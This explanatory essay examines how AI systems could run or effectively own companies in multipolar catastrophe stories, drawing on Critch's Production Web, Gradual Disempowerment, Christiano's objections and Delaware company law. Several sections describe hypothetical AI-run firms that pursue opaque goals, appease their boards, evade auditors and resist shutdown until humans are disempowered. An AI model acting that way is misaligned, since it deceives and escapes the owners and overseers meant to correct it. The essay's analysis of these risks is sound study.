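# AI systems as owners and operators of firms in multipolar catastrophe stories

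## Owning, controlling and running a firm

Multipolar catastrophe stories describe how advanced AI could lead to human extinction, or to people permanently losing control of their future, without any single AI system, company or state being the cause. "Multipolar" means that many AI systems, firms or states hold power and none dominates. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), tells several such stories. In one, the Production Web, automated companies trade with one another until nobody can stop them.

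Companies are the usual actors in these stories because competition pushes them toward automation whether or not anyone wants the result. A firm that automates its decisions fills orders faster and more cheaply than one that waits for people, and its rivals must follow or lose customers. Once several firms have automated fully, they do best by dealing with each other, since a supplier with human staff slows them down. Critch and Stuart Russell described this in 2023 as a gradual handover of control, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) quotes their passage as matching its own concern about the slow loss of human influence. No single step in the handover has to look reckless. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells the story with firms automating one department at a time, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) traces the loss of control to a run of small decisions that each save time or money.

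Critch gives most of his automated firms a human board but doesn't mention their shareholders. The phrase "AI-run company" makes this omission easy to miss because it doesn't distinguish between owning, operating and controlling a firm. The owner is the person or entity legally entitled to the firm's profits and remaining assets, usually with a right to choose its managers. The operator makes the everyday decisions, whether or not it owns anything. Control is the practical power to change what the firm does, and whoever has it may be neither owner nor operator.

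### What a company is in law

A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies both qualify. *Foundations of Corporate Law* (Armour, Hansmann and colleagues, 2017) explains that companies qualify mostly for convenience. A manufacturer has contracts with hundreds of suppliers, employees and customers, who all find it easier to deal with one party, distinct from whoever owns or manages the business. The company's assets form a separate pool. The company's creditors have first claim on that pool, and an owner's personal creditors cannot break it up to collect what they are owed.

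*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that no AI system has yet received legal personhood and that responsibility for what companies do still traces back to identifiable humans. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on superintelligence and legal personality, treats that link as the main difference between companies and AI systems. A company's decisions ultimately trace back to human agents and shareholders, while an AI system's actions may be opaque even to its makers. This contrast weakens if an AI system makes all of a company's decisions, because they then no longer trace back to a human. That can happen inside an ordinary company, without a legislature having to grant the AI system any legal status.

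A corporation's owners are its shareholders. Armour and colleagues treat ownership as two rights, to control the firm and to receive its net earnings. Shareholders exercise control mainly by electing a board of directors. Many American firms choose Delaware's company law. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board manages the business or directs those who do, and every director must be a natural person, meaning a human being. (California and Nevada have the same rule, as *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, a post on a corporate-law blog, points out.) Holders of a majority of the shares can normally vote out any director, with or without a reason. The board appoints officers, such as a chief executive, who run the firm from day to day and sign its documents.

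A limited liability company, or LLC, is a looser form that needs no board. Its owners are called members, and their operating agreement sets most of its rules. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, the members manage the company themselves unless the agreement appoints a manager. Members and managers must both be "persons". The Code's long list of persons includes human beings, partnerships, trusts, corporations, other LLCs and governments, but not software.

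Both forms give their owners limited liability, so owners can, as a rule, lose only what they put in. An LLC's debts are its own, whether they come from a broken contract or an injury to a stranger, and under the Delaware Code nobody owes them merely for being a member or manager. Armour and colleagues note that owners with unlimited liability want to be hands-on, because careless management could ruin them. Owners whose losses are capped can spread their money over many firms and give little attention to any of them. Absentee ownership, which matters in catastrophe stories, is therefore an ordinary product of company law and much older than AI. Armour and colleagues are less sure that the cap should apply to claims by accident victims, who never had a chance to negotiate terms with the company that hurt them.

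### How a signature binds a company

A company can sign a contract only through someone or something else. The law of agency governs how this works, and the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) summarizes that law for the United States. Legally, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The "agent" in "AI agent" is a computing term with no legal meaning. A purchasing manager has actual authority to buy lithium if she reasonably believes, from what the company has told her, that it wants her to. She has apparent authority if the seller reasonably believes she is authorized and can trace that belief to something the company itself did. Either kind of authority is enough to bind the company.

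Deborah DeMott, in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, describes a 2006 case in which a buyer had neither actual nor apparent authority to act for a company. He bought scrap railcars by email, dismantled and removed them, and paid $115,757.36 with a check that bounced. The seller sued a company called Recovery Express because the buyer's email address was on its domain, though he held no position there. The court refused to bind the company, reasoning that otherwise a night watchman with an email account could sign whatever the president could. In an older case, the Edison company sent an agent to hire singers and privately told him to promise payment only out of each recital's takings. He offered the usual unconditional terms, and the company had to honor them because the singers had no reason to suspect an unusual limit.

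DeMott argues that a computer program cannot be an agent because it is not a person. In law it is the instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, even when it makes deals with no human watching. An employer can sometimes avoid liability for an employee who was acting for his own purposes, but DeMott allows the user of a malfunctioning program no such escape, even if the program did something that neither its user nor its designer expected. She was writing about the ordering programs of twenty years ago, and the comparison with a fax machine fits less well for a system that plans, negotiates and hires. Still, California has since moved in the same direction. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI cannot argue in defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though other defenses remain open, such as arguing that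 the harm was unforeseeable. The law firm Baker Botts notes that the rule took effect on January 1, 2026.

### One battery company, four arrangements

A hypothetical Delaware company makes large batteries for power grids. It buys lithium under long-term contracts, earns $10 million a year and has $20 million in assets. A faulty battery burns down a customer's warehouse and causes $50 million in damage. AI could have any of four roles in this company.

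| Arrangement | Who can sign | Who gets the profit | Who can stop the firm | Who pays for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool under human managers | Human officers; software for routine orders | Shareholders | Managers, the board, shareholders | The company |
| AI chief executive under a human board | The AI system, as the company's instrument; a human officer for formal papers | Shareholders | The board, and shareholders by replacing it | The company |
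| Wholly AI-run, one passive human owner | The AI system, as the company's instrument | The owner | The owner, unless she has signed the power away | The company; the owner only in special cases |
| Wholly AI-run, no human owner | The AI system, under the company's own rules | Nobody; it stays in the company | Courts, regulators, unpaid creditors, whoever supplies its computers | The company, as far as its assets go |

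When a firm uses AI as a tool, software forecasts the price of lithium and drafts the supply contract, and a human officer reads and signs it. The firm's owners, operators and those in control are all human, though they are not the same people. This split between owning a firm and controlling it predates AI. Shareholders have always struggled to monitor professional managers, and Armour and colleagues count the conflict between the two groups among the three main problems company law exists to solve.

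An AI system could do a chief executive's job, picking the suppliers, setting the prices and approving the lithium contract. Any title it had would be informal, since Delaware's statute speaks of offices as held by persons, and a careful company would keep a human officer for tasks such as signing share certificates. The shareholders would still own the firm, and the directors would keep their full legal right to intervene, including by voting to replace the system. But they might not know when to do so, and their practical control may be slight, because the system would make thousands of decisions between board meetings and write the reports that provide much of what they know about its performance.

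The arrangement with one passive owner suits an LLC better, because a corporation would need at least one human director. Suppose a woman inherits the battery company, leaves every decision to the AI system and lives on the money it sends her. Legally, she probably still manages the firm, and the system's signature counts because the system is her company's instrument. She can also close the business, because the Delaware Code by default lets members who hold more than two thirds of the interest in profits vote to dissolve an LLC, and she holds all of it.

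The owner of an LLC can give up most of her control over it. In ordinary agency law, a principal can nearly always revoke an agent's authority, whatever the two have agreed. Delaware's LLC statute, however, lets a member delegate all her management powers to other persons, and the delegation is irrevocable if it says so, unless the operating agreement provides otherwise. Since software is not a person, the delegate would have to be something like a management company that uses the AI system. If the operating agreement also removes the default vote to dissolve the firm, an owner who has made such a delegation keeps little besides the profits.

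The warehouse fire shows the arrangement's other weakness. The company can pay only $20 million of the damage, so the customer or insurers bear the remaining $30 million, while the owner loses her business but keeps her house. A plaintiff in California might argue that she "used" the AI system, but it seems an open question whether someone who never touches a system has used it.

A 2026 Delaware proposal is meant to close this gap. Fortune (2026) describes a new entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), in which an AI agent would manage daily affairs. A single human or organizational member would have to keep the company adequately funded. According to PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents*, that member would lose limited liability for underfunding the company or using it for fraud. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a similar entity, the "A-corp",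 in *How to Count AIs*. Identifiable humans would own it and AI systems would run it. Only acts carrying its unique digital certificate would bind it, so that every act could be traced to an owner.

Without its owner, the battery company would be an ownerless firm, a legal entity with no human owner anywhere up its chain of ownership. A company whose only member is another company is not ownerless if a human owns that other company. Shawn Bayern argues in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* that some US states' LLC statutes already allow ownerless firms. No owner would draw the $10 million a year, so the AI system could spend it on more factories or computers.

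Firms without owners already exist. Armour and colleagues count nonprofits as ownerless because nobody connected with a nonprofit may both control it and have a right to its earnings, and some successful industrial firms take that form. But nonprofits ordinarily have people on their boards, whereas no human controls the ownerless battery company or has a right to its earnings.

The AI system cannot own this company because it is not a legal person. The company owns the factory, nobody owns the company, and the AI system decides what the company does. This is roughly as close as an AI system could get to owning a firm under existing law. To own one in the strict sense, it would first need a legislature or a court to make it a legal person.

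Bayern doubts that a lone, passive member makes much difference. He suggests that her authority to change the rules is a formality, and that a contract could remove even that. He seems right that courts could not coherently accept a firm with such a member and reject one with no members. But the difference matters more in a catastrophe story. The passive owner takes money out of the firm every year, which an ownerless firm could have used to grow. She may also stop being passive and intervene, for example if she reads about the fire in the newspaper. Bayern's point therefore holds fully only once she has signed her powers away.

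### Which arrangement does a story need?

We can assess a multipolar catastrophe story by asking which of these four arrangements it needs, that is, the smallest role for AI systems in firms that still allows every step to happen. Different steps can need different arrangements. For automated companies to trade mainly with each other, AI systems must be able to make binding deals, which an AI chief executive under a human board can do. For a company to accumulate wealth that no human can ever claim, somebody has to remove its owners. A ban on AI ownership will not prevent a story that works entirely with human shareholders in place, but it might prevent one whose turning point depends on ownerless firms, provided that governments can enforce it.

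There are four competing views on the risks of AI systems running or owning firms. The first is that AI systems only need to run firms for people to lose control, because competition will push people out of the decisions even while they hold every share. The second, held by some economists and AI researchers, is that human ownership keeps AI-run firms serving people, because people still have the profits and the right to replace the management. The third is that AI ownership is the dangerous step, because wealth and power can then build up beyond anyone's reach. The fourth, which Arbel and colleagues partly share, is that AI-run firms should have legal standing, so that when an AI system does harm, people can sue the firm and courts can fine it and seize its assets.

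## The view that running firms is enough

On this view, people could lose control of the economy while still owning every company in it. AI systems would only need to make the decisions in firms that outcompete those run by people, and could do so without property or legal rights. Critch's Production Web stories are the most detailed account of how this might happen. In one fast version, software organizations acquire their own assets, but the three slower versions have no AI owners.

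### Three versions of the Production Web

In Critch's version 1a, competing software companies sell a "management assistant" that studies a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can do almost all of their job, including settling quarrels between staff. The software spreads through nearly every industry, sometimes replacing the chief executive, and companies that hold back fall behind. Highly automated companies close deals fastest, so those in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade among themselves. Manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything join them, and together these companies can operate without buying anything from outside. One of them then develops an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management software. Within a few years most of the companies have retired all their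 human workers on generous terms.

People are better off at this point, because goods are cheap and plentiful. The danger comes from the AI systems' goals. Each company's goal looks roughly like maximizing production in its sector, but its real goal is encoded in a large, opaque network that developers trained on business results. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow for them, and pay each other in digital currencies that leave auditors no paper trail. Their human board members, "concerned and overwhelmed", can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts offer little help, since antitrust policy is based on harm to consumers, and low prices leave consumers no worse off. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' goals are harmful, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies then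 use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

Version 1b reverses the order in which jobs are automated. Coding assistants replace engineers first, and some companies use them to build software that negotiates deals. The automated manager comes later, and the rest of the story is the same.

In version 1c, the banks and governments resist more. Some banks automate to keep pace, so the money stays within the banking system, and regulators demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and how society will benefit. But some countries ask for less, attract the companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or become less important. When people finally call for a shutdown, governments find that it would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

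No shares change hands in these three versions, so the ownership entries below simply assume that ordinary company law continues to apply.

| Step in the story | Who owns the firms | Who runs them | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms adopt software that manages (1a, 1c) or writes code (1b) | Human shareholders | Human managers, with software | Each firm's managers and board |
| Firms that hold back lose ground | Human shareholders | Mostly AI systems | Any board willing to fall behind; governments |
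| Automated firms trade with each other and retire their workers | Human shareholders | AI systems | Boards, one firm at a time; banks and regulators |
| Firms abandon banks (1a, 1b), or some banks automate too (1c) | Human shareholders | AI systems | Governments, but without records (1a, 1b) or with laxer countries undercutting them (1c) |
| People realize that the firms' goals are harmful | Human shareholders, at least on paper | AI systems | Nobody, short of civil war |

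The board members keep their seats but lose control of the firm. The directors of the battery company, for example, could still legally vote to replace their AI chief executive. But they would then have to bring back managers who retired years ago and compete with rivals that sign lithium contracts in seconds. A board that acts alone mostly harms its own firm, which loses its customers to other companies.

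### Does it matter who owns the firms?

Critch calls this kind of pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that tends to reach the same outcome whichever people, firms or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic, since different people can lead at different times and the group still ends up in the same place. In the Production Web, competition keeps the process heading toward the same outcome by rewarding faster production and eliminating slower production, whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first.

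If Critch is right, making one company's AI system safe, or shutting that company down, will not prevent the outcome, because another company can take its place. He thinks people would also have to reduce the competitive pressure and find more cooperative ways for firms to deal with each other. In a review posted under the essay, a reader questions how strong the pressure is, noting that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automated ones. This seems a fair criticism of how quickly events unfold in the stories. Weaker competition would give owners and governments more time, but would not by itself reverse the trend.

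Critch's versions 1a, 1b and 1c vary the jobs and the banks but not the shareholders. Whether a pension fund, one heiress or nobody owns the battery company, the company gains by buying the management software, and its AI system can sign the same contracts and replace the same workers. Up to this point in the story, changing the owner matters no more than changing the order in which jobs are automated.

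Ownership starts to matter once the company has money to spare, because human owners can take the profits out. If owners everywhere did this, the automated companies would grow more slowly and would have to make more of what people want to buy, since people would have the money. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) distinguishes between technological self-replication and financial self-sustenance in a machine-based economy. The factories in the Production Web can already build more factories, but their ability to pay for them depends partly on whether their owners leave the profits in.

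Human owners can also order a company to stop, and if its AI system obeys, nobody needs to overcome any defenses. The end of the story therefore requires AI systems that disobey, owners who never give the order, or, as in version 1c, large numbers of people who side with the companies. (The AI researcher Paul Christiano has objected that such stories are really about misaligned AI systems, ones that don't do what their owners want.) None of these possibilities requires an AI system to own anything, but they all require human ownership to have stopped working as a means of control.

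### How owners could lose influence

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, explains how that could happen even if every AI system does what its user asks. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well today for two reasons. People steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and neither can function without human work and thought. Kulveit and colleagues consider this dependence the more important reason, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

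In the paper's example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because they have jobs. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI systems do the work, most of the money stops going to workers, and what people want has less effect on what firms produce.

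Several pressures besides the competition Critch describes push firms in this direction. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computers, while a human expert takes years to train. Minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes apply to human workers and have few equivalents for AI. People also stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people to hire and makes the expectation come true.

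In the paper's milder outcome, "relative disempowerment", people are rich, perhaps because they own shares or receive government payments, but they make a shrinking part of the economy's decisions. Nearly all economic activity might end up serving AI operations, such as building ever more computers for purposes no human cares about. In the more extreme outcome, "absolute disempowerment", people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

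The milder outcome fits human ownership well, but the extreme one is harder to reconcile with it. If people own the companies bidding up the price of land, they also own the profits and could use them to buy food. People without shares might starve, which would be a catastrophe, but some humans would still hold great power. For everyone to lose out, the companies would have to keep their profits permanently, or the income would have to go to non-human recipients. The paper doesn't specify which of these would happen. It describes AI systems as commanding a growing share of resources, which could mean owning them or managing them for others, and it mentions only in passing that some systems might effectively own themselves.

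*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) separates these cases. It first assumes that human-owned AI companies administer the proceeds of AI services, then considers a "dual" economy in which transformative AI captures a growing share for itself, so that growth speeds up but people no longer enjoy the results. The technology is equally powerful in both cases, but the income goes to different recipients. This is evidence that ownership matters, at least in stories that end in poverty.

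Beren Millidge argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) that humans would lose their position even if they owned everything. He compares them to Europe's landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and political power but still lost its dominance. Factories, railways and other new kinds of capital grew faster than farmland, and much of the gain went to newcomers. If newcomers capture 1% of the value in each round of growth, the original owners' share halves in about 69 rounds. Millidge suspects that real incumbents keep less than half of the value, in which case their share would halve in a single round.

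But Millidge's newcomers are AI agents that build up their own capital. If they cannot own anything, their earnings belong to a company and its human shareholders, and wealth only moves between people. This part of his case is therefore about AI ownership. Another part does support the view that running firms is enough. Shareholders already struggle to monitor managers, and Millidge expects this to get harder when the managers are AI systems that think faster than their investors and coordinate easily with one another. Humans could then pass the practical point of no return while they still own nearly everything in name.

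### Why governments might not protect the owners

Shareholders who lose control of a company would normally turn to the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that they may not be able to rely on it, because AI also weakens people's influence over the state. Citizens have had bargaining power because governments needed them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A government funded by taxes on AI-run firms needs them less. The paper compares such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their populations. Automating the police and army would also remove a safeguard, the possibility that the people told to enforce an order will refuse.

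Companies can use their profits to influence politics and culture, as tobacco companies did for decades. People may also get more of their news, advice and companionship from AI systems, and some may come to oppose restrictions on those systems. Each change makes the others harder to resist. Remedies can also backfire. If a government taxes AI-run firms and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of on wages, and the government has little need of them.

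The paper lists limits on AI ownership of assets as a possible remedy, alongside mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue. According to the paper, such limits would probably be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs firms, the stronger their incentive to get around it, and countries that adopt the rule may fall behind those that don't. On this view, a ban on AI ownership would delay the problem but not remove its cause, since firms would still gain by handing decisions to AI systems.

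### Bob's business

In the arguments so far, owners are ignorant, outmatched or unprotected. Katja Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, describes an owner who takes the risk knowingly. Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will determine whether his business thrives or struggles. He suspects that if everyone does this, AI systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as people who expect climate change to be a disaster still buy gasoline vehicles for their businesses. In the end the AI systems put all the resources in the universe into many thriving 21st-century businesses, and the future is worthless.

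Critch quotes Grace's summary of the deal, "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". Grace herself wanted to show that the usual labels for AI disasters don't fit such a case. It is partly misuse, since Bob knowingly chose it, and partly misalignment, since the AI systems had goals that nobody gave them. It may also have been an accident by legislators who left the decision to Bob.

Bob keeps his business throughout. The AI systems don't need to own businesses, only to influence what businesses do with their resources, while the owners' firms succeed in name. The example explains well why an owner might not use his full legal power, since Bob gets the benefit and the harm falls on people centuries later. But over several hundred years, many generations of Bob's heirs would have to keep making his choice, including those alive late enough to suffer the harm. And if the AI systems faithfully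 served whoever owned the business, the heirs could at some point tell them to use the resources for something better. Grace accepts that the outcome needs misaligned AI as well as a willing Bob.

### Recent models and evidence

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models firms whose owners foresee a collective loss and cause it anyway. In the model, *N* identical firms compete in one market. Replacing a worker with AI saves a firm *s*, the wage minus the cost of the AI. The laid-off worker then spends less, so the market loses sales worth *ℓ*. The firm bears only *ℓ/N* of this loss, and its rivals bear the rest. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and *k* sets how fast the difficulty rises. A firm maximizing its own profit automates a share (*s* − *ℓ/N*)/*k* of its tasks, but the firms' combined profit would be highest if each automated a share (*s*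 − *ℓ*)/*k*.

Suppose AI costs 30% of a wage, laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income in this market. Then *s* is 0.7 of a wage and *ℓ* is 0.35. With seven firms and *k* equal to one wage, each firm automates 65% of its tasks, although they would all earn the most if each automated 35%. Under the model's profit formula, the extra automation destroys nearly three quarters of what the owners could have gained. Paying workers a share of the profits narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Agreements between firms fail because each firm profits by breaking them. A tax on every automated task, here about 0.3 of a wage, solves the problem.

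So human owners with perfect foresight can fail to restrain automation that hurts them, which supports an important step in Critch's story. But the model doesn't show them losing control, because they still make the decisions and a government can still correct the result. The outcome also depends on how people divide ownership. An investor with an equal stake in all seven firms would want each to stop automating at 35%, because she would bear the whole loss in sales.

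The closest real case so far is inside the AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, tracks how these companies are delegating AI research to AI agents. Anthropic's model Claude writes more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. AI also does much of the review. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week and people read about 50, which Pistillo and colleagues estimate to be at most about one in a million of all records. Decisions have moved to AI more slowly, and people still set the broad direction and approve major steps such as releasing a model. But the share of Anthropic's research and development work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

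This sequence resembles version 1b, with engineering first and management later, and the pressure behind it is the one Critch described. Once machines do most of the work, the remaining human steps slow the whole process. Anthropic reports that Claude spends about 80% of its working sessions waiting for a person, so removing the wait would make them five times as fast. All this has happened in companies with human investors and executives, without any AI system owning a share. Those people have not yet lost control, since they still make the most consequential decisions, but Pistillo and colleagues report that the companies expect to complete the handoff in 2027 or 2028.

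*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. The assumption has held so far, and Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. It is less certain to hold in the later stages of these scenarios, because if firms lose customers, as *The AI Layoff Trap* predicts, they will also have less money to spend on AI.

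A board might fully control its own company's AI systems and still be unable to control what happens between companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, makes this point about AI agents in general. An organization that governs every agent in a system can change the whole system, but when several organizations' agents share a marketplace, each organization can change only its own agents. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents. Failures can then arise from how the agents interact, which no single organization controls. The Production Web is an extreme example, in which every board might find its own company's contracts reasonable.

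Full automation may not be necessary. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win while their human members let the AI make the value judgments, important work could drift away from human values while people remain formally in charge. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes a similar danger, that supervisors who must approve too many requests may start approving them out of habit and so hold authority in name only. This is a plausible account of how Critch's board members become overwhelmed.

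Automation could also strengthen owners. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out that owners give managers discretion because nobody can plan for every event. When software can compute the right decision, owners need a manager's judgment less and can write detailed instructions into the company's charter or contracts. This would help the battery company's owners if they could state in advance what they wanted, such as a limit on borrowing. It would help much less with a system like the one in version 1a, whose real goal nobody can determine.

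### What the view assumes about human owners

To stop the process, owners would have to notice it, be willing to give up some profit, act together across many firms, and have their orders obeyed. The view assumes that in most of the firms that matter, owners fail to meet at least one of these conditions. Early on, the most likely failures are those of Bob, who doesn't want to stop, and of the seven competing firms, none of which can afford to stop alone. Both can happen even if the owners aren't foolish and the AI systems are obedient. But in both cases the owners keep their legal powers, so they could still change course once the danger became obvious.

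The later stages need a stronger assumption. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could keep formal authority after losing real influence, but that they are permanently disempowered only if they also have no realistic way to regain that influence. A majority shareholding looks like such a way. The view must therefore assume that owners could not use their shares to regain influence even if most of them wanted to, because the AI systems would ignore them, people could not live without the firms' output, or the state would no longer enforce their rights. It must also assume that owners leave enough profit in the firms for the automated economy to keep growing. The view depends much more on how weak shareholders are than on whether AI systems can own property.

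## The view that human ownership keeps AI-run firms serving people

A company that replaces its whole staff with AI still has shareholders, and on this view they keep it serving people. Shareholders want money to buy houses, medicine and holidays. An AI system that faithfully runs the company for them will make whatever sells, pay them the proceeds and change course when they ask. If every company works like this, the economy can automate completely and its output will still go to people. A catastrophe would require something to go wrong between shareholders and their companies, and supporters of this view think the storytellers rarely explain what that would be.

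The economist Tyler Cowen gives a loose version of the argument in Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a short response to *Gradual Disempowerment*. People were already cloning the Chinese company DeepSeek's models for tiny sums, so he expects AI to be decentralized, with many checks and balances and "plenty of human ownership to boot". He also doubts that AI systems would unite against people. He notes that a society could overpower any one person if everyone else united against her, but this hardly ever happens except to extreme criminals, because the others don't collude well enough. He expects Chinese and American AI systems to collude even less.

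Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the paper never assumed collusion among AI systems. Its scenario depends on humans failing to coordinate. He also rejects the idea that humans will own, and therefore control, every AI system, arguing that many people will choose to set theirs free. He is right about collusion, but his point about ownership changes the scenario, since an AI system without an owner is a different danger from one that escapes its owner's control. He comes closer to answering Cowen when he adds that owners who keep some control over their AI systems will lose to owners who give it up. Critch had made that argument four years earlier, and Paul Christiano had disputed it.

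### Christiano's objection to Critch

In the comments under Critch's essay, Christiano asked why the companies in the Production Web would try to maximize production. If the battery company's AI chief executive were aligned with the shareholders, it would still automate every job, trade with other automated companies and produce about as efficiently as any rival. Competition explains this behavior but not what happens to the proceeds, which an aligned chief executive would presumably use as the shareholders wished. Christiano asked which decision by an aligned company would turn its resources against the shareholders. He pointed out that people who trade with each other also produce a great deal, and that most of it ends up as things people want.

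He found the story's ending especially hard to explain. In it, the machines still get their factories and electricity while farmland, drinking water and oxygen run out. He argued that aligned systems would put the same effort into keeping their shareholders alive, and that an aligned chief executive would tell the board where things were heading long before those resources ran out.

Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. In his example, an AI chief executive at first meets the board regularly, and the directors' comments keep it close to what they want. But the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to act without them. Even if it warns the directors that it will serve them less well, they tell it to go ahead. Every board does the same while wishing the others would stop, and they never reach an agreement, partly because of antitrust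 law. Each company moves further from what its owners wanted, even though its AI system has followed instructions.

Christiano sees it as a central example of misalignment when a system keeps its directors happy with each decision but drifts away from what they really want. Another participant suggested that the two men were picturing meetings that required very different amounts of work. If one team could bring the system back into line in a couple of days, the system was only slightly misaligned, and the meetings were skipped because of competition. The system was badly misaligned from the start if correcting it took a large part of the effort that went into training it. This diagnosis seems fair, and it suggests that the dispute could be settled by finding out how much speed a company loses by keeping its AI system answerable to its owners.

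### Can owners afford to spend their profits?

Critch also argued that entities whose only plan for their resources is to acquire more tend to outcompete entities that value something else, such as "humans having good relationships with their children". By this reasoning, a company that keeps all its profits can invest more than one that pays them to people, so companies that keep their profits gradually take over the economy.

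Christiano agreed that this happens but thought it very slow. Suppose the average owner reinvests 99% of her income and another reinvests 95%. He estimated that the second owner's share of the economy would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. A simple model in which everyone earns the same return gives a smaller loss. It multiplies her share by *G*^(*b*/*a* − 1), where *G* is the factor by which the economy grows, *a* is the fraction of income the average owner reinvests and *b* is the fraction she reinvests. With Christiano's numbers, her share falls by about 31%.

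However, an owner who reinvests 95% of her income is frugal. If she spends half of it while everyone else reinvests everything, her share falls to one hundredth of its original size under the same formula. She is still 100 times richer than when she started, so she can buy far more manufactured goods. But if she is bidding against the others for land or political influence, her share matters more than her wealth. Christiano's arithmetic is therefore better evidence that owners can stay rich than that they can stay powerful.

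He had other reasons for thinking the effect too weak to matter. Taxes usually move far more money than this from savers to spenders, and wars redistribute property much faster than differences in saving do. Critch accepted that looking after people takes few resources in the long run but thought that ignoring their values could bring a large advantage early on. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A subculture that puts business efficiency first forms inside one of them and grows too gradually for any leader to react. The subculture makes its host more productive, and the other culture has to copy it to keep up.

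Christiano asked why people who want power for its own sake should beat people who want human flourishing but invest just as much. Critch answered that businesses devoted to production have simple and similar aims, so they cooperate easily, even across borders, and together overwhelm the cultures they came from. Christiano didn't see why they would, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods away to Chinese firms would lose ground to one that sold them, and its American owners would also want it to sell them.

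Critch and Christiano ended their discussion without agreeing. Critch never produced a convincing case of firms cooperating against their own shareholders, and without one his story seems to need misaligned AI. Christiano understood the shareholders in that story to end up receiving no profits from firms they own in name, and concluded that researchers should work on making AI systems do what their users want. He did not argue that legal ownership alone would protect people, and his objection supports human ownership as a safeguard only if that work succeeds.

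Another commenter extended the objection to governments, arguing that the leading powers regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. In the commenter's view, these powers would learn of the danger in time if their AI advisers were honest, and they are few enough to reach an agreement and could enforce it. Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10% chance this century that competing cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

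### Stockholders of last resort

Critch and Christiano argued about companies with human shareholders. Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) had already considered companies whose shareholders are other automated companies. His example is a firm that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technological progress, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Then algorithms replace the inventor and the chief executive, and robots replace the workers, with each change increasing profits. Next, a venture capital fund run by software buys the firm, which now sells its batteries for trucks that carry raw materials. If this happens in every industry, the economy keeps growing and expands to new mines and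 perhaps other planets, but nobody benefits.

Alexander then considers whether this story could happen. The simplest economy without people would be a closed loop of two companies, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses mining robots to produce steel. Each accepts the other's product in place of money, so both could expand indefinitely without a human customer. But he has trouble explaining how such a loop would begin. The first companies must have sold things to people, the next ones sold things to those companies, and so on. Nobody has a reason to finance a loop that serves no one, so it would have to form by accident. Small accidents of this kind do happen, as when two pricing algorithms pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million, but raising a price is much easier than building a steel industry.

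If both companies in the loop have human shareholders, trading steel for robots would leave those shareholders owning more and more mining equipment but receiving no income. As soon as they wanted income, they would tell at least one of the companies to start selling to outsiders. The loop stays closed only if the owners cannot give that order, choose not to or don't exist.

Alexander thinks that there will always be human owners somewhere. A fund may own the battery company and a second fund may own the first, but people had to put up the original money, which makes humans the "stockholders of last resort". He isn't sure, and asks his readers whether this is right. It is true of ordinary companies but not of nonprofits, and it would not be true of the LLCs without members that Bayern describes.

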